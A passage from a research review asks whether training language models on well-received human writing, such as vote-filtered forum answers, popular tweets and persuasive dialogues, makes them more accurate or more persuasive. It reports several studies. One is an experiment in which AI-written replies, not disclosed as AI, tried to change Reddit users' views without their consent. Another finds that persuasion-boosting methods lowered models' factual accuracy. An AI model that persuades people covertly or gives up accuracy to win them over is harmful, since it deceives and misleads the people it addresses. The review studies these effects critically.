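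Researchers disagree about the reason. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites similar evidence from Kang and colleagues, who found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses in the unfamiliar examples it trained on. But *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the problem mainly to interference, in which new facts disrupt stored facts that the model represents in similar ways. The model forgets more when these representations overlap more.

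The effect also appears on other kinds of question, which fits the habit explanation better. It is smaller there (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3), which fits interference better, but this is weak evidence because the benefit of known facts also shrank, from 7.3 to 3.2. Both mechanisms may operate.

Developers can avoid most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early worked, as did removing the unknown facts. They also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set where half the questions were unknown. At the early stopping point, the resulting model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall with further training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes adding a few known facts late in training. The method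 in the 2026 paper on interference penalizes the model for drifting too far from its earlier outputs, which lets it learn new facts while forgetting fewer old ones.

A vote filter includes none of these precautions. It keeps an expert's answer whether or not the model has the knowledge to support it, and forum users probably seldom upvote "I don't know". Very strict selection might add to the risk by leaving so little text that a developer trains the model on it many times. But the experiments used one model and short factual answers, so they don't show how much a model would learn to fabricate from a million forum posts.

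### Training on popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, came closer to testing audience selection itself. They built two training sets of about 1.22 million tokens each from a million public posts on Twitter (now X). One contained tweets shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 interactions, counting likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control set contained tweets longer than 100 tokens with no interactions.

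They gave further next-token training on these sets, or on mixtures of the two, to four existing models: Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned every model on the same 5,000 instructions so that failures to follow the test format would not dominate the results.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. The researchers asked the model to reason step by step before answering them. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text.

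| Share of popular, short tweets | ARC-Challenge with written reasoning | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |
| No training on tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 |

Scores fell slowly at first and then faster as the share of popular, short tweets rose. The other three models also did worse on ARC-Challenge after training on the popular, short tweets than after training on the control set, but the gaps were smaller, at 6.7 points for the smallest Qwen model, 3.9 for the 4-billion-parameter one and 4.5 for the largest, compared with 14.9 for Llama.

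Short tweets contain little reasoning, so length alone could explain the effect. To test this, Xing and colleagues separated the two criteria, again using Llama 3 8B.

| Tweets compared | First group | Control | Difference on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 interactions against none, ignoring length | 54.1 | 70.7 | −16.6 |
| Under 30 tokens against over 100, ignoring popularity | 65.2 | 75.2 | −10.0 |

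Selecting for popularity alone harmed written reasoning more than selecting for shortness alone. On RULER, shortness did more harm, lowering the score by 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity. In a separate experiment that used neither criterion, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted tweets into high-quality ones and junk such as clickbait and conspiracy theories. Training on this junk lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 8.9 points, and mixing in 20% high-quality tweets removed the loss. Selecting for popularity seems to have picked out something harmful that judging the content missed.

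The cause of the decline is unclear. The popular, short tweets had as varied a vocabulary as the control tweets and fewer duplicates. They were angrier, more negative and more likely to refer to the person who wrote them, but the researchers did not establish that any of these traits caused the decline.

The model's mistakes suggest that it had partly picked up a style. After training on popular, short tweets, it gave no reasoning in 75% of its wrong answers, compared with 30% after training on tweets selected only for shortness. When the test asked for an answer without written reasoning, training on the popular, short tweets lowered its score by only 4.6 points relative to the control, instead of 14.9. Much of the damage may therefore come from a learned habit of answering immediately.

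However, the habit was hard to remove. Fine-tuning on 50,000 general instructions instead of 5,000 still left the model 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge. Asking it to criticize and revise its own answers made them worse. Critiques from GPT-4o-mini helped, but GPT-4o-mini was also correcting facts and logic.

Applying these results to filtered imitation calls for caution. Even the control group's score fell, from 77.2 to 72.1. Training on ordinary web pages lowered the score further, to 66.6, so about half of the 20-point effect of popular, short tweets could come from the extra training itself. The most useful baseline for a vote filter is training on unselected tweets, which resulted in a score of 66.8. Selecting for popularity alone lowered the score by another 12.7 points, which is a large drop, but the result comes from one model.

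The main experiments were also small, using models of at most 8 billion parameters and very little text by pretraining standards. Xing and colleagues did train one much larger model, Llama 3 70B, on the popular, short tweets. Its ARC-Challenge score without written reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7, nearly as much as the 8B model's 5.9-point drop. This run had no control group, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the tweets' popularity.

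Twitter is also an unusual place to measure approval, because people reply to posts they dislike and a famous account can get 500 interactions for almost anything. On Stack Exchange, 500 votes are usually better evidence that an answer is good, and the answer is likely to contain an explanation. The researchers caution against extending the result to sites such as Reddit, where posts are often longer and more argumentative.

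The experiment also didn't test persuasion. The closest measure was a personality questionnaire, on which Llama scored 75.7 for psychopathy after training on popular, short tweets and 39.7 after training on the control tweets. The largest Qwen model scored 1.1 and 0.3, so the effect may be specific to Llama, and a model that gives psychopathic answers isn't necessarily persuasive. The study found that training on what audiences engaged with reduced models' reasoning ability, but it gives no evidence that this training made them more persuasive.

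### Inferring what the page leaves out

Some of this evidence may understate what a capable model can learn from good text. A model could memorize the refrigerator's 600 kilowatt-hours, at a saving of 12. But if it learned how power, running time and electricity prices are related, it could better predict figures in thousands of answers about appliances, including ones it had never seen. That knowledge would be useful as often as a stock phrase is. Once the model has mastered the style, most of the remaining penalty must come from the content. With enough text, the best way to predict experts might be to acquire some of their expertise, even if they never explain it.

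How far this goes depends on the model and the amount of text. It is more plausible in pretraining, where a model is trained on trillions of tokens, than in fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger model steadily improved results, while adding more imitation data did not. They argued that their data was far too small to transfer ChatGPT's knowledge.

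Some evidence suggests that even fine-tuning teaches more than style. Gekhman and colleagues compared training a model on facts it always got right with training it on facts it only sometimes got right. On test questions about other facts it only sometimes got right, the first version scored 60.1% and the second 69.9%. The training sets had the same format and neither included the test questions, so the choice of content mattered. But the second version was making better use of knowledge it already had, which is easier than reconstructing an expert's unstated reasoning.

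A better test would fine-tune two copies of a model, one on highly rated answers and one on ordinary answers with the same topics, length and layout. If the first copy were more accurate on new questions whose answers appeared in neither set, it would have learned something beyond style. If its advantage grew with the size of the starting model, that would favor the view that capable models infer the knowledge behind the text. If only its ratings improved, that would support the more pessimistic view that it had learned only style.

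The questions would need to be ones whose correct answers weren't in the model's training data. A current model that formats 999,999 bytes correctly may have worked out the boundary itself or trained on Lundblad's correction.

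## How a copy can outperform the people it copied

An imitator can also beat its demonstrators by giving the answer that most of them give, if they make different mistakes. It doesn't have to infer anything they left unsaid.

### The commonest answer

Temperature is a setting in the program that picks each token from a language model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program uses those probabilities unchanged. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favors the most likely tokens. Close to 0, it picks the most likely token almost every time.

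Suppose every demonstrator on a forum gets 60% of questions right, and the wrong answers to each question are split evenly among four alternatives. A model that copies them perfectly is right 60% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, 90% of the time at 0.5, and almost always when the temperature is close to 0. At the lower temperatures it beats everyone it copied, although it has learned only how often people give each answer.

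Suppose that 60% of the demonstrators make the same crowd-pleasing mistake and the other 40% are right. At a temperature of 1, the copy makes the mistake 60% of the time. At a temperature close to 0, it makes the mistake almost every time, which is worse than copying a demonstrator at random.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that chess models can outperform the players they imitate. They trained small models to predict the next move in written records of online games, and gave each model only games by players rated up to a certain ceiling. They did not give the models the rules or any view of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

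As the researchers had predicted, the models surpassed their demonstrators only at low temperatures. The researchers proved that if every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given question, a perfect copy at a temperature of 1 scores the average of its demonstrators, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's score. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning for the model trained on the weakest demonstrators by an average of only about 2 percentage points per position. In a few positions, the chance rose by more than 5 points, probably because the model stopped copying blunders.

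A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, an ordinary amateur rating, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was not diverse enough. In common positions, players in the higher-rated datasets chose from a narrower range of moves. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who blunders at random, but players rated 1500 seem to share more of their weaknesses, and a majority vote can't remove a weakness that the majority has. The researchers also caution that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

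This method works less well for forum answers than for chess moves. At low temperature, the copy picks the most common next token, which may not lead to the most common conclusion. If 60% of answers are right but open in six different ways, and the other 40% are wrong and all open with "Yes", the copy will start with "Yes" and probably go on to give the wrong answer. Developers can avoid this by sampling many complete answers and choosing the most common conclusion.

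Averaging favors competence over persuasion, provided that people make different errors, because correct answers to a factual question agree with each other while good ways of persuading a reader may not. The most common way to open an argument, for example, is probably a cliché. Sampling at a low temperature might prevent the occasional insult that loses a reader, but there is no obvious reason it would make a case unusually persuasive.

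### What different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave averaging a harder test. They simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places, so the model could not already know the facts. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. After training on 100 of these experts, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. Averaging worked because the experts' false beliefs were independent. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and describe another way to surpass demonstrators that does not depend on a majority being right.

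If a doctor gets 90% of medical questions and 50% of legal ones right, and a lawyer does the reverse, each averages 70% over equal numbers of both. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, a model that perfectly copies their combined answers is right 82% of the time in both fields, even at a temperature of 1. The copy gets 70%, the same as each expert's average, if they split both fields equally, and 58% if each writes 80% of the answers in the other's field. Abreu and colleagues prove more generally that a copy of two experts can beat both only if the one who is better on a question also tends to be the one who answers it.

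They then divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. It rose as the experts kept more closely to the areas they knew.

Some questions require knowledge that no single demonstrator has in full. One expert may know who composed a piece of music and another where that composer was born, so neither can say where the piece's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on single facts from many experts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step facts that one expert knew in full. On two-step questions that no single expert could answer, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varied rewordings of the single facts raised this to 37%. The model got over 60% right when it wrote down the intermediate step, which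 splits the question into two easier ones that individual experts could have answered.

A copy can combine its demonstrators' knowledge, but not easily. The experiments did not test whether a copy can discover skills that none of the experts had.

Combining different people's abilities could also make a copy more persuasive. It might present a doctor's facts in a comedian's style, and argue about any subject with a specialist's detail. Style is probably easier to combine than knowledge, since a joke's structure works on almost any subject.

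### Asking for a record score

Another approach is to show the model each demonstration's score during training and later ask it for a higher one. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) did this with video games and simulated robots. Its training records list each situation, the action taken and the score still to come, so the model learns which actions go with which scores. To use the model, a developer enters a high target and subtracts points as the model earns them. For a model trained on forum posts, the vote total would come before each answer in the training data, and a user could then ask for an answer with 10,000 votes.

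Chen and colleagues found that the model's scores generally followed the targets it was given. On the Atari game Seaquest, they could set a target above the best score in the data, which they took as a sign that the method can sometimes extrapolate. But the model scored only 2.5 on that game, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player.

Asking a model for a higher score than any in its training data often fails. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared Decision Transformer with a simpler method that also takes a target score, using a simulated walking robot. When most of the training data was poor, the simpler method's performance dropped quickly once the target passed roughly the best score in the data. Decision Transformer's performance held steady, apparently because it ignored the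 target. To check this, the researchers merged the target with the description of the situation so that the model could not ignore it, and its performance then collapsed too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that nothing in training determines what a model should do with a target it has never seen.

Scoring higher than any demonstration may also require combining the good parts of several. One forum answer might have the right diagnosis but a muddled explanation, while another might clearly explain a wrong diagnosis. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that score-conditioned models may struggle to combine such parts if they never appeared together in one demonstration.

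Even a score within the range of the data can mislead, because some demonstrators earned it by luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a choice between a safe option that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles has a 50% chance of paying 1 but averages −2.5. If demonstrators choose equally among the three, then of those who received exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe option and one-third took that gamble. A model asked for a score of 1 copies these proportions and averages −0.17, although the safe option would have given it 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the records with a score of 1 never include the times the gamble lost.

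To correct for luck, Paster and colleagues group records by behavior and label each with its group's average score. This raised performance from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, where 1 is the maximum. A forum developer could similarly label each answer with the average votes of similar answers, so that posting at a lucky hour counted for less. That would remove luck from the score but leave appeal in it. Asking a model for a higher vote total would still mostly be asking for more appeal, and would add competence only to the extent that readers reward accuracy.

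### Speed and stamina

Even a copy that writes no better than a person works faster than one, and its thousandth answer of the day is as careful as its first. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that when the demonstrator is a slow computer program, the trained copy can also handle much larger problems than the original could in practice. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines billions of human-like intelligences on a server, copying themselves and merging what they learn. A model that only imitates could be copied this way, but the copies would have nothing new to merge, because the model stops learning when its training ends.

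Speed makes a model more competent when something can check its work. If a copy solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one correct one 97% of the time. For code, a test can identify a correct attempt. A question about health or money may have no quick test, and a developer who lets readers choose among the ten answers is again selecting for appeal.

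A copy needs a checker less for persuasion. It can answer every objection at any hour with another relevant point, and the experiments in the next section trace AI's measured persuasive advantage to this kind of throughput. Scale also multiplies mistakes, because a thousand copies of one model might all misplace the same zero in a refrigerator's electricity use, which a thousand forum users would seldom do.

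### Whether human text limits a predictor

All these routes start from human-level material, but some people think that learning to predict human text could itself produce superhuman ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model that processes text from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With large enough primes, no human could do that. Similarly, a scientist writes down an experiment's result after seeing it, but the model has to predict it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same case against the common belief that a model can't become smarter than the smartest people who wrote its training text.

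Critics largely accept that training continues to reward improvement beyond human ability, but they dispute what follows from this. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post objects that the task of being human has no upper limit either, since smarter people also do better at predicting the world and achieving their goals. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people also predict what they will sense next, so the training task doesn't settle what a mind can do. Another objection is that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to how well a particular model will do it, just as studying for an exam with an unsolvable question doesn't teach students to solve it, and that the model's size, design and data matter more.

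A model can also be more capable than its writing suggests. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors and perform them on stage, without being as error-prone herself. A reply to *GPTs are predictors not imitators* instead calls the model a simulator, because it can generate text step by step from the probabilities it has learned. Under either description, a perfect predictor of forum users would write like them, mistakes included. A user would benefit from its greater ability only if something brought it out, such as a low sampling temperature or a request for a better answer.

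Steven Byrnes identifies a different limit in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). People who study a new subject for months change their brains as they go, while a trained imitator's parameters stay fixed. In the comments, Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on those ideas, because it would have to make sense of the textbooks afresh for each token, in a limited number of steps, and the concepts depend on one another too deeply for that. A commenter replies that the model could write itself explanations in terms it already understands and use those in later steps. The commenter adds that current models are bad at this, and that reinforcement learning might teach them to do it.

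Nobody had tried the experiment, and Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence. The successes of leading models don't settle the question, because their training includes much more than imitation. Another reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the question academic for that reason. The question still matters for a system trained only on well-received human writing, which would have no reinforcement learning to teach it the skill Byrnes says is missing.

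Learning to predict people could make a model more persuasive as well as more competent. Whole forum threads show how readers respond to an argument, so a model that predicts them well has to learn something about what changes minds. A developer who keeps only the top answers removes most of that evidence, along with the arguments that failed.

### What a vote filter changes

Keeping only successful demonstrations improves a copy even without the other routes. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a perfect copy of the successes never succeeds less often than a copy of everything. For a single choice, the relative gain equals the variance in success rates divided by the square of their average. If people choose equally often between two approaches that succeed 20% and 80% of the time, 80% of their successes come from the better approach. A copy of those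 successes therefore chooses the better approach 80% of the time and succeeds 68% of the time instead of 50%, a relative gain of 36%. If the success rates are 49.5% and 50.5%, the gain is almost zero.

The gain can be large when the filter measures the real goal. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a character had to pick up a key and later reach a door. Moving at random succeeded 3.1% of the time. A model that copied 10,000 random attempts succeeded 1.6% of the time, while one that copied only the successful attempts succeeded 95.1% of the time.

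If "success" means a high vote total, Russo's guarantee applies to votes. The effect on accuracy depends on how sharply votes separate the available choices and how well votes correlate with accuracy across those choices. If votes separate the choices twice as sharply as accuracy does and the correlation is 0.5, filtering on votes improves accuracy as much as filtering on accuracy itself. If the correlation is 0.1, the improvement is a fifth as large, and if it is negative, accuracy falls.

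A vote filter can also change which answer is most common. Suppose 60% of answers to a question are right, 30% share an attractive mistake and 10% make other mistakes. An unfiltered copy at low temperature is always right. If the attractive mistake is three times as likely as the other answers to pass the filter, it makes up 56% of the answers that remain, and a copy trained on those is always wrong at low temperature. The filter can also help. If 30% of answers are right, 40% share a mistake and the rest make various other mistakes, a filter that passes right answers twice as often as wrong ones makes the right answer the most common.

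Sampling at low temperature exaggerates tone too. If 55% of the selected answers open with a confident assertion and 45% with a qualification, a model that always picks the likelier opening will sound confident every time. It can therefore be more uniformly assertive than its demonstrators, even if none of them is especially assertive.

Filtering answers by votes probably makes a copy worse at combining different people's knowledge. A question about an obscure tax form may attract only twelve readers, so even a perfect answer would miss a 500-vote threshold, while a popular generalist's guess about tax might pass. Selecting the top-voted answers within each topic would keep more of the specialists' answers, but voters might still not recognize them.

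Strict filters also leave less to learn from. On eight simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, Chen and colleagues found that copying only the top 10% of the data, instead of all of it, raised the average score from 39.5 to 56.7, slightly above Decision Transformer's 56.1. On Atari games with little data, the same filter lowered the score from 138.9 to 28.5 on Breakout and from 85.2 to 2.5 on Pong. General skill evidently came partly from the mediocre play that the filter discarded. A model that has to infer experts' unstated knowledge from their writing may need ordinary text for the same reason, which favors pretraining on a broad collection before applying the filter.

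Luck becomes a problem again when the threshold is very high. Russo simulated 100 options, 99 of them volatile with an average payoff of 0.5 and one with a reliable payoff of about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds picked out the reliable option better than a filter designed to match the true average payoff. Above a certain level, the filter favored the volatile options because their occasional very high payoffs crossed the threshold, and the copy did worse than choosing at random. The forum equivalent may be a reckless joke that usually gets few votes but occasionally gets 10,000. Filtering doesn't change the model's speed or stamina, so the model can repeat that joke as quickly and as often as a good answer.

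## Whether copying well-received writing makes a model more persuasive

To measure persuasion, researchers have to find out what people thought before and after reading something. Finding out whether people liked it is easier, and two of the experiments in which copying successful writing worked best measured only what people liked. In experiments that tracked changes in opinion, copying mostly added little.

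### Writing that readers like better

Companies often tweet the same message several times in different words, and one version may get far more likes than another. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) used these repeated messages to study the effect of wording. From 180 million company tweets, they assembled 1.57 million pairs in which the same account had posted two similar messages within 45 days and one had done clearly better. Pairing removes much of the effect of luck and visibility on the score, because both tweets went to roughly the same followers.

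The researchers then fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it to predict how many likes a tweet would get, to write a tweet that would get a stated number of likes, and to turn the less-liked tweet of a pair into the more-liked one. Because the training included predicting likes, it did not test imitation alone.

Singh and colleagues compared the trained model with others by having them compete at writing tweets. The table gives the models' average Elo ratings. On this scale, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

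| Writer | Average Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Companies' more-liked tweets | 1357 |
| Trained model, best version | 1304 |
| GPT-4o | 1251 |
| GPT-4 | 1213 |
| Companies' less-liked tweets | 979 |
| Vicuna before this training | 877 |

Before training, the model wrote worse tweets than the companies' unsuccessful ones, but afterward it was good enough to beat them 87% of the time. It also overtook GPT-4, a much larger model. But the companies' successful tweets would still beat it about 58% of the time. A version of the model rated higher than those tweets on only two of twelve tasks, by 14 and 2 rating points, or win rates of 52% and 50%. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on persuasive content could take a model beyond the best human examples, but these two results are weak evidence for that.

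A more serious problem is that the competition's judge was another language model. The researchers trained it on likes in much the same way as the competitor, and it picked the more-liked of two real tweets about 81% of the time. If the judge wrongly associates a certain phrasing with popularity, the competitor has probably learned the same association and will win matches because of it. No followers saw the new tweets, so nobody knows how many likes they would have received.

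Human skill at this task may also be easy to exceed. Singh and colleagues compared how much marketers at a large company had spent on each of more than 1,000 advertisements with how it performed. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.21, so the marketers had little idea which advertisements would work.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models imitate much more distinguished writers and had people judge the results. They asked graduates of creative writing programs, and several chatbots, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT on that author's complete works. Then 28 readers trained in creative writing and 516 college-educated members of the public chose between a human passage and a machine's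 without knowing which was which.

The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage. The middle column converts the paper's odds ratios into percentages.

| Readers and question | Chatbots given instructions and examples | ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
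| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' verdict. General readers had already thought the chatbots wrote better than the graduates, and fine-tuning widened the lead.

Much of the improvement may have come from removing clichés and other signs of machine writing. Detection software flagged 97% of the chatbots' original passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's. Trained writers tended to dislike flagged passages, partly because of their clichés, while general readers hardly minded. The model did no better when imitating authors who had published more, which fits the earlier evidence that a model learns style quickly.

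The human competitors were also imitating the acclaimed authors, so the experiment shows that a model can beat other imitators over a page or so when the instructions already specify the content. It doesn't show that a model can surpass the authors it imitates, because Chakrabarty and colleagues did not compare the model's passages with the authors' own. Like the tweet experiment, this one measured appeal, since none of the passages was meant to change a reader's opinion.

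### Copying comments that had changed minds

A developer who wants a persuasive model can select examples that changed someone's mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried this on r/ChangeMyView, where posters award deltas to replies that change their views. According to their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025 from accounts that did not disclose that an AI was writing.

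The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. In the first, unmodified language models saw only the post. In the second, the models also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's history. In the third, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas. This third kind is filtered imitation, because the model was trained to imitate comments selected for having changed someone's mind.

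| Writer of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models, with guesses about the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| Unmodified models, with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on delta-winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The fine-tuned model won deltas three times as often as human users, but only about half as often as the unmodified models, which had never trained on the forum's successes. The human figure is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who made little effort. Among users who commented often, the fine-tuned model ranked at about the 88th percentile, and among those who had also won at least 30 deltas before, it ranked at the 75th. The unmodified models ranked at the 98th and 96th percentiles.

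Fine-tuning may have made GPT-4o less persuasive by making it write more like the people whose comments it copied. Those comments had all succeeded once, but some had succeeded by luck, for instance because the poster was already wavering. With new posters, their writers would presumably have won deltas much less than 17% of the time on average. If so, GPT-4o was already more persuasive than they were before fine-tuning, and had little to gain by writing more like them.

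The experiment can't establish this, because the groups differed in other ways. The unmodified replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so part of the gap may reflect the other two models. The sample was also small, with 478 posts left after the researchers dropped those that users later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the fine-tuned model won about 14 deltas and the unmodified models about 27.

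The system wrote 16 drafts for every post, and a language model chose among them in a knockout tournament, so the 9% reflects selection as well as copying. The selection may not have added much, because language models seem to be poor judges of what changes people's minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models' judgments with posters' own verdicts on the replies they received. Agreement was between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same weakness would affect any experiment that relies on a machine to judge persuasion.

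The posters had not consented to take part. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher read every comment before it went online, but the researchers planned to tell the community only after the experiment ended. After the experiment became public, they decided not to publish the results.

### Copying successes or choosing among replies

A much larger experiment directly compared copying with another use of the same kind of data. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults took part in studies with 19 language models. Most of them discussed a political issue with a model that was trying to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between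 people who had this kind of conversation and a control group who did not.

To test copying, researchers fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first study (9,270 in the preprint). To test choosing replies by their predicted effect instead, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn of a new conversation, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

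Without either method, the Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points, nearly a third more. Copying added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Combining the methods showed no sign of an extra benefit. With the reward model, the small Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

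One likely reason for the difference is that a single conversation is weak evidence of which words persuade, because how far someone's opinion moves depends mostly on the person. Suppose the words account for 5% of the variation in opinion change, and a developer keeps the sixth of conversations with the most change. Opinion change in these conversations averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, but their words are only about 0.3 standard deviations more persuasive than average, which is all a model would gain by copying them perfectly.

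A reward model can average out much of this noise because it learns from tens of thousands of conversations which replies tend to persuade. If its predictions correlate at 0.5 with a reply's true persuasiveness, choosing the reply it rates highest out of 12 raises persuasiveness by about 0.8 standard deviations. The program also chooses again at every turn, based on what the person has just written. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same records can be more useful for training a reward model than for training a model to imitate the replies.

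Choosing among replies helps only if the replies differ. When Hackenburg and colleagues applied the method to commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, it added an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. They suggest that these models' replies may be too similar for the reward model's choice to make much difference.

The dialogues that Llama copied came from conversations with GPT-4o and twelve other language models, so the experiment didn't test whether copying persuasive people would help. The experiment also used conversations, while forum writing consists largely of single messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message.

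A smaller experiment with single messages had the opposite result. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) showed 835 Americans texts on ten political questions, such as whether to expand the Supreme Court. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a public collection of persuasive arguments compiled by Anthropic raised the average change in attitude by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations. Further training the model to prefer the more effective of two arguments for the same claim made no significant difference.

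This result deserves less weight for several reasons. Before training the model on arguments, Dalmiere and colleagues had trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, because it otherwise refused to write persuasive text. Training on arguments may have helped mainly by teaching it to argue again. The preference training used the same collection of arguments, so the model had little new to learn from it. In this experiment, GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, although GPT-4o's 200-word messages moved British participants by 6.1 points in the larger study. The researchers also did not preregister their plan, and they tested preference training rather than choosing the best of a dozen replies.

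Still, the two results may be compatible, because copying seems to help most when a model starts out writing much worse than what it copies. Vicuna's tweets were worse than the ones companies' followers had ignored, trained readers disliked the chatbots' clichés, and a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites probably argued badly. On r/ChangeMyView, the unmodified models were already far more persuasive than the average user, and the model trained to copy was less persuasive than they were. The Llama models fit this pattern less well, because copying barely helped them even though GPT-4o, one of the models they copied, was somewhat more persuasive.

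### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy. The ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, the search version rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
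|---|---|---|
| Llama copies persuasive dialogues | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model chooses Llama's replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama 405B has instructions to use made-up information, not just information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

Copying persuasive dialogues made the Llama models more accurate, contrary to what the pessimists would predict. One possible reason is that the small Llama, which got about 30% of its claims wrong, was copying dialogues by more accurate models. The result is only mildly reassuring about filtering for persuasion, because copying didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive. If dialogues passed the filter largely by luck, the models would mostly have learned what persuasive and unpersuasive AI dialogues have in common.

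Methods that did increase persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models given this instruction were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and it worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. It raised the number of checkable claims the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

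Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across everything they tested. Conversations with this combination would contain an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation they tested had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

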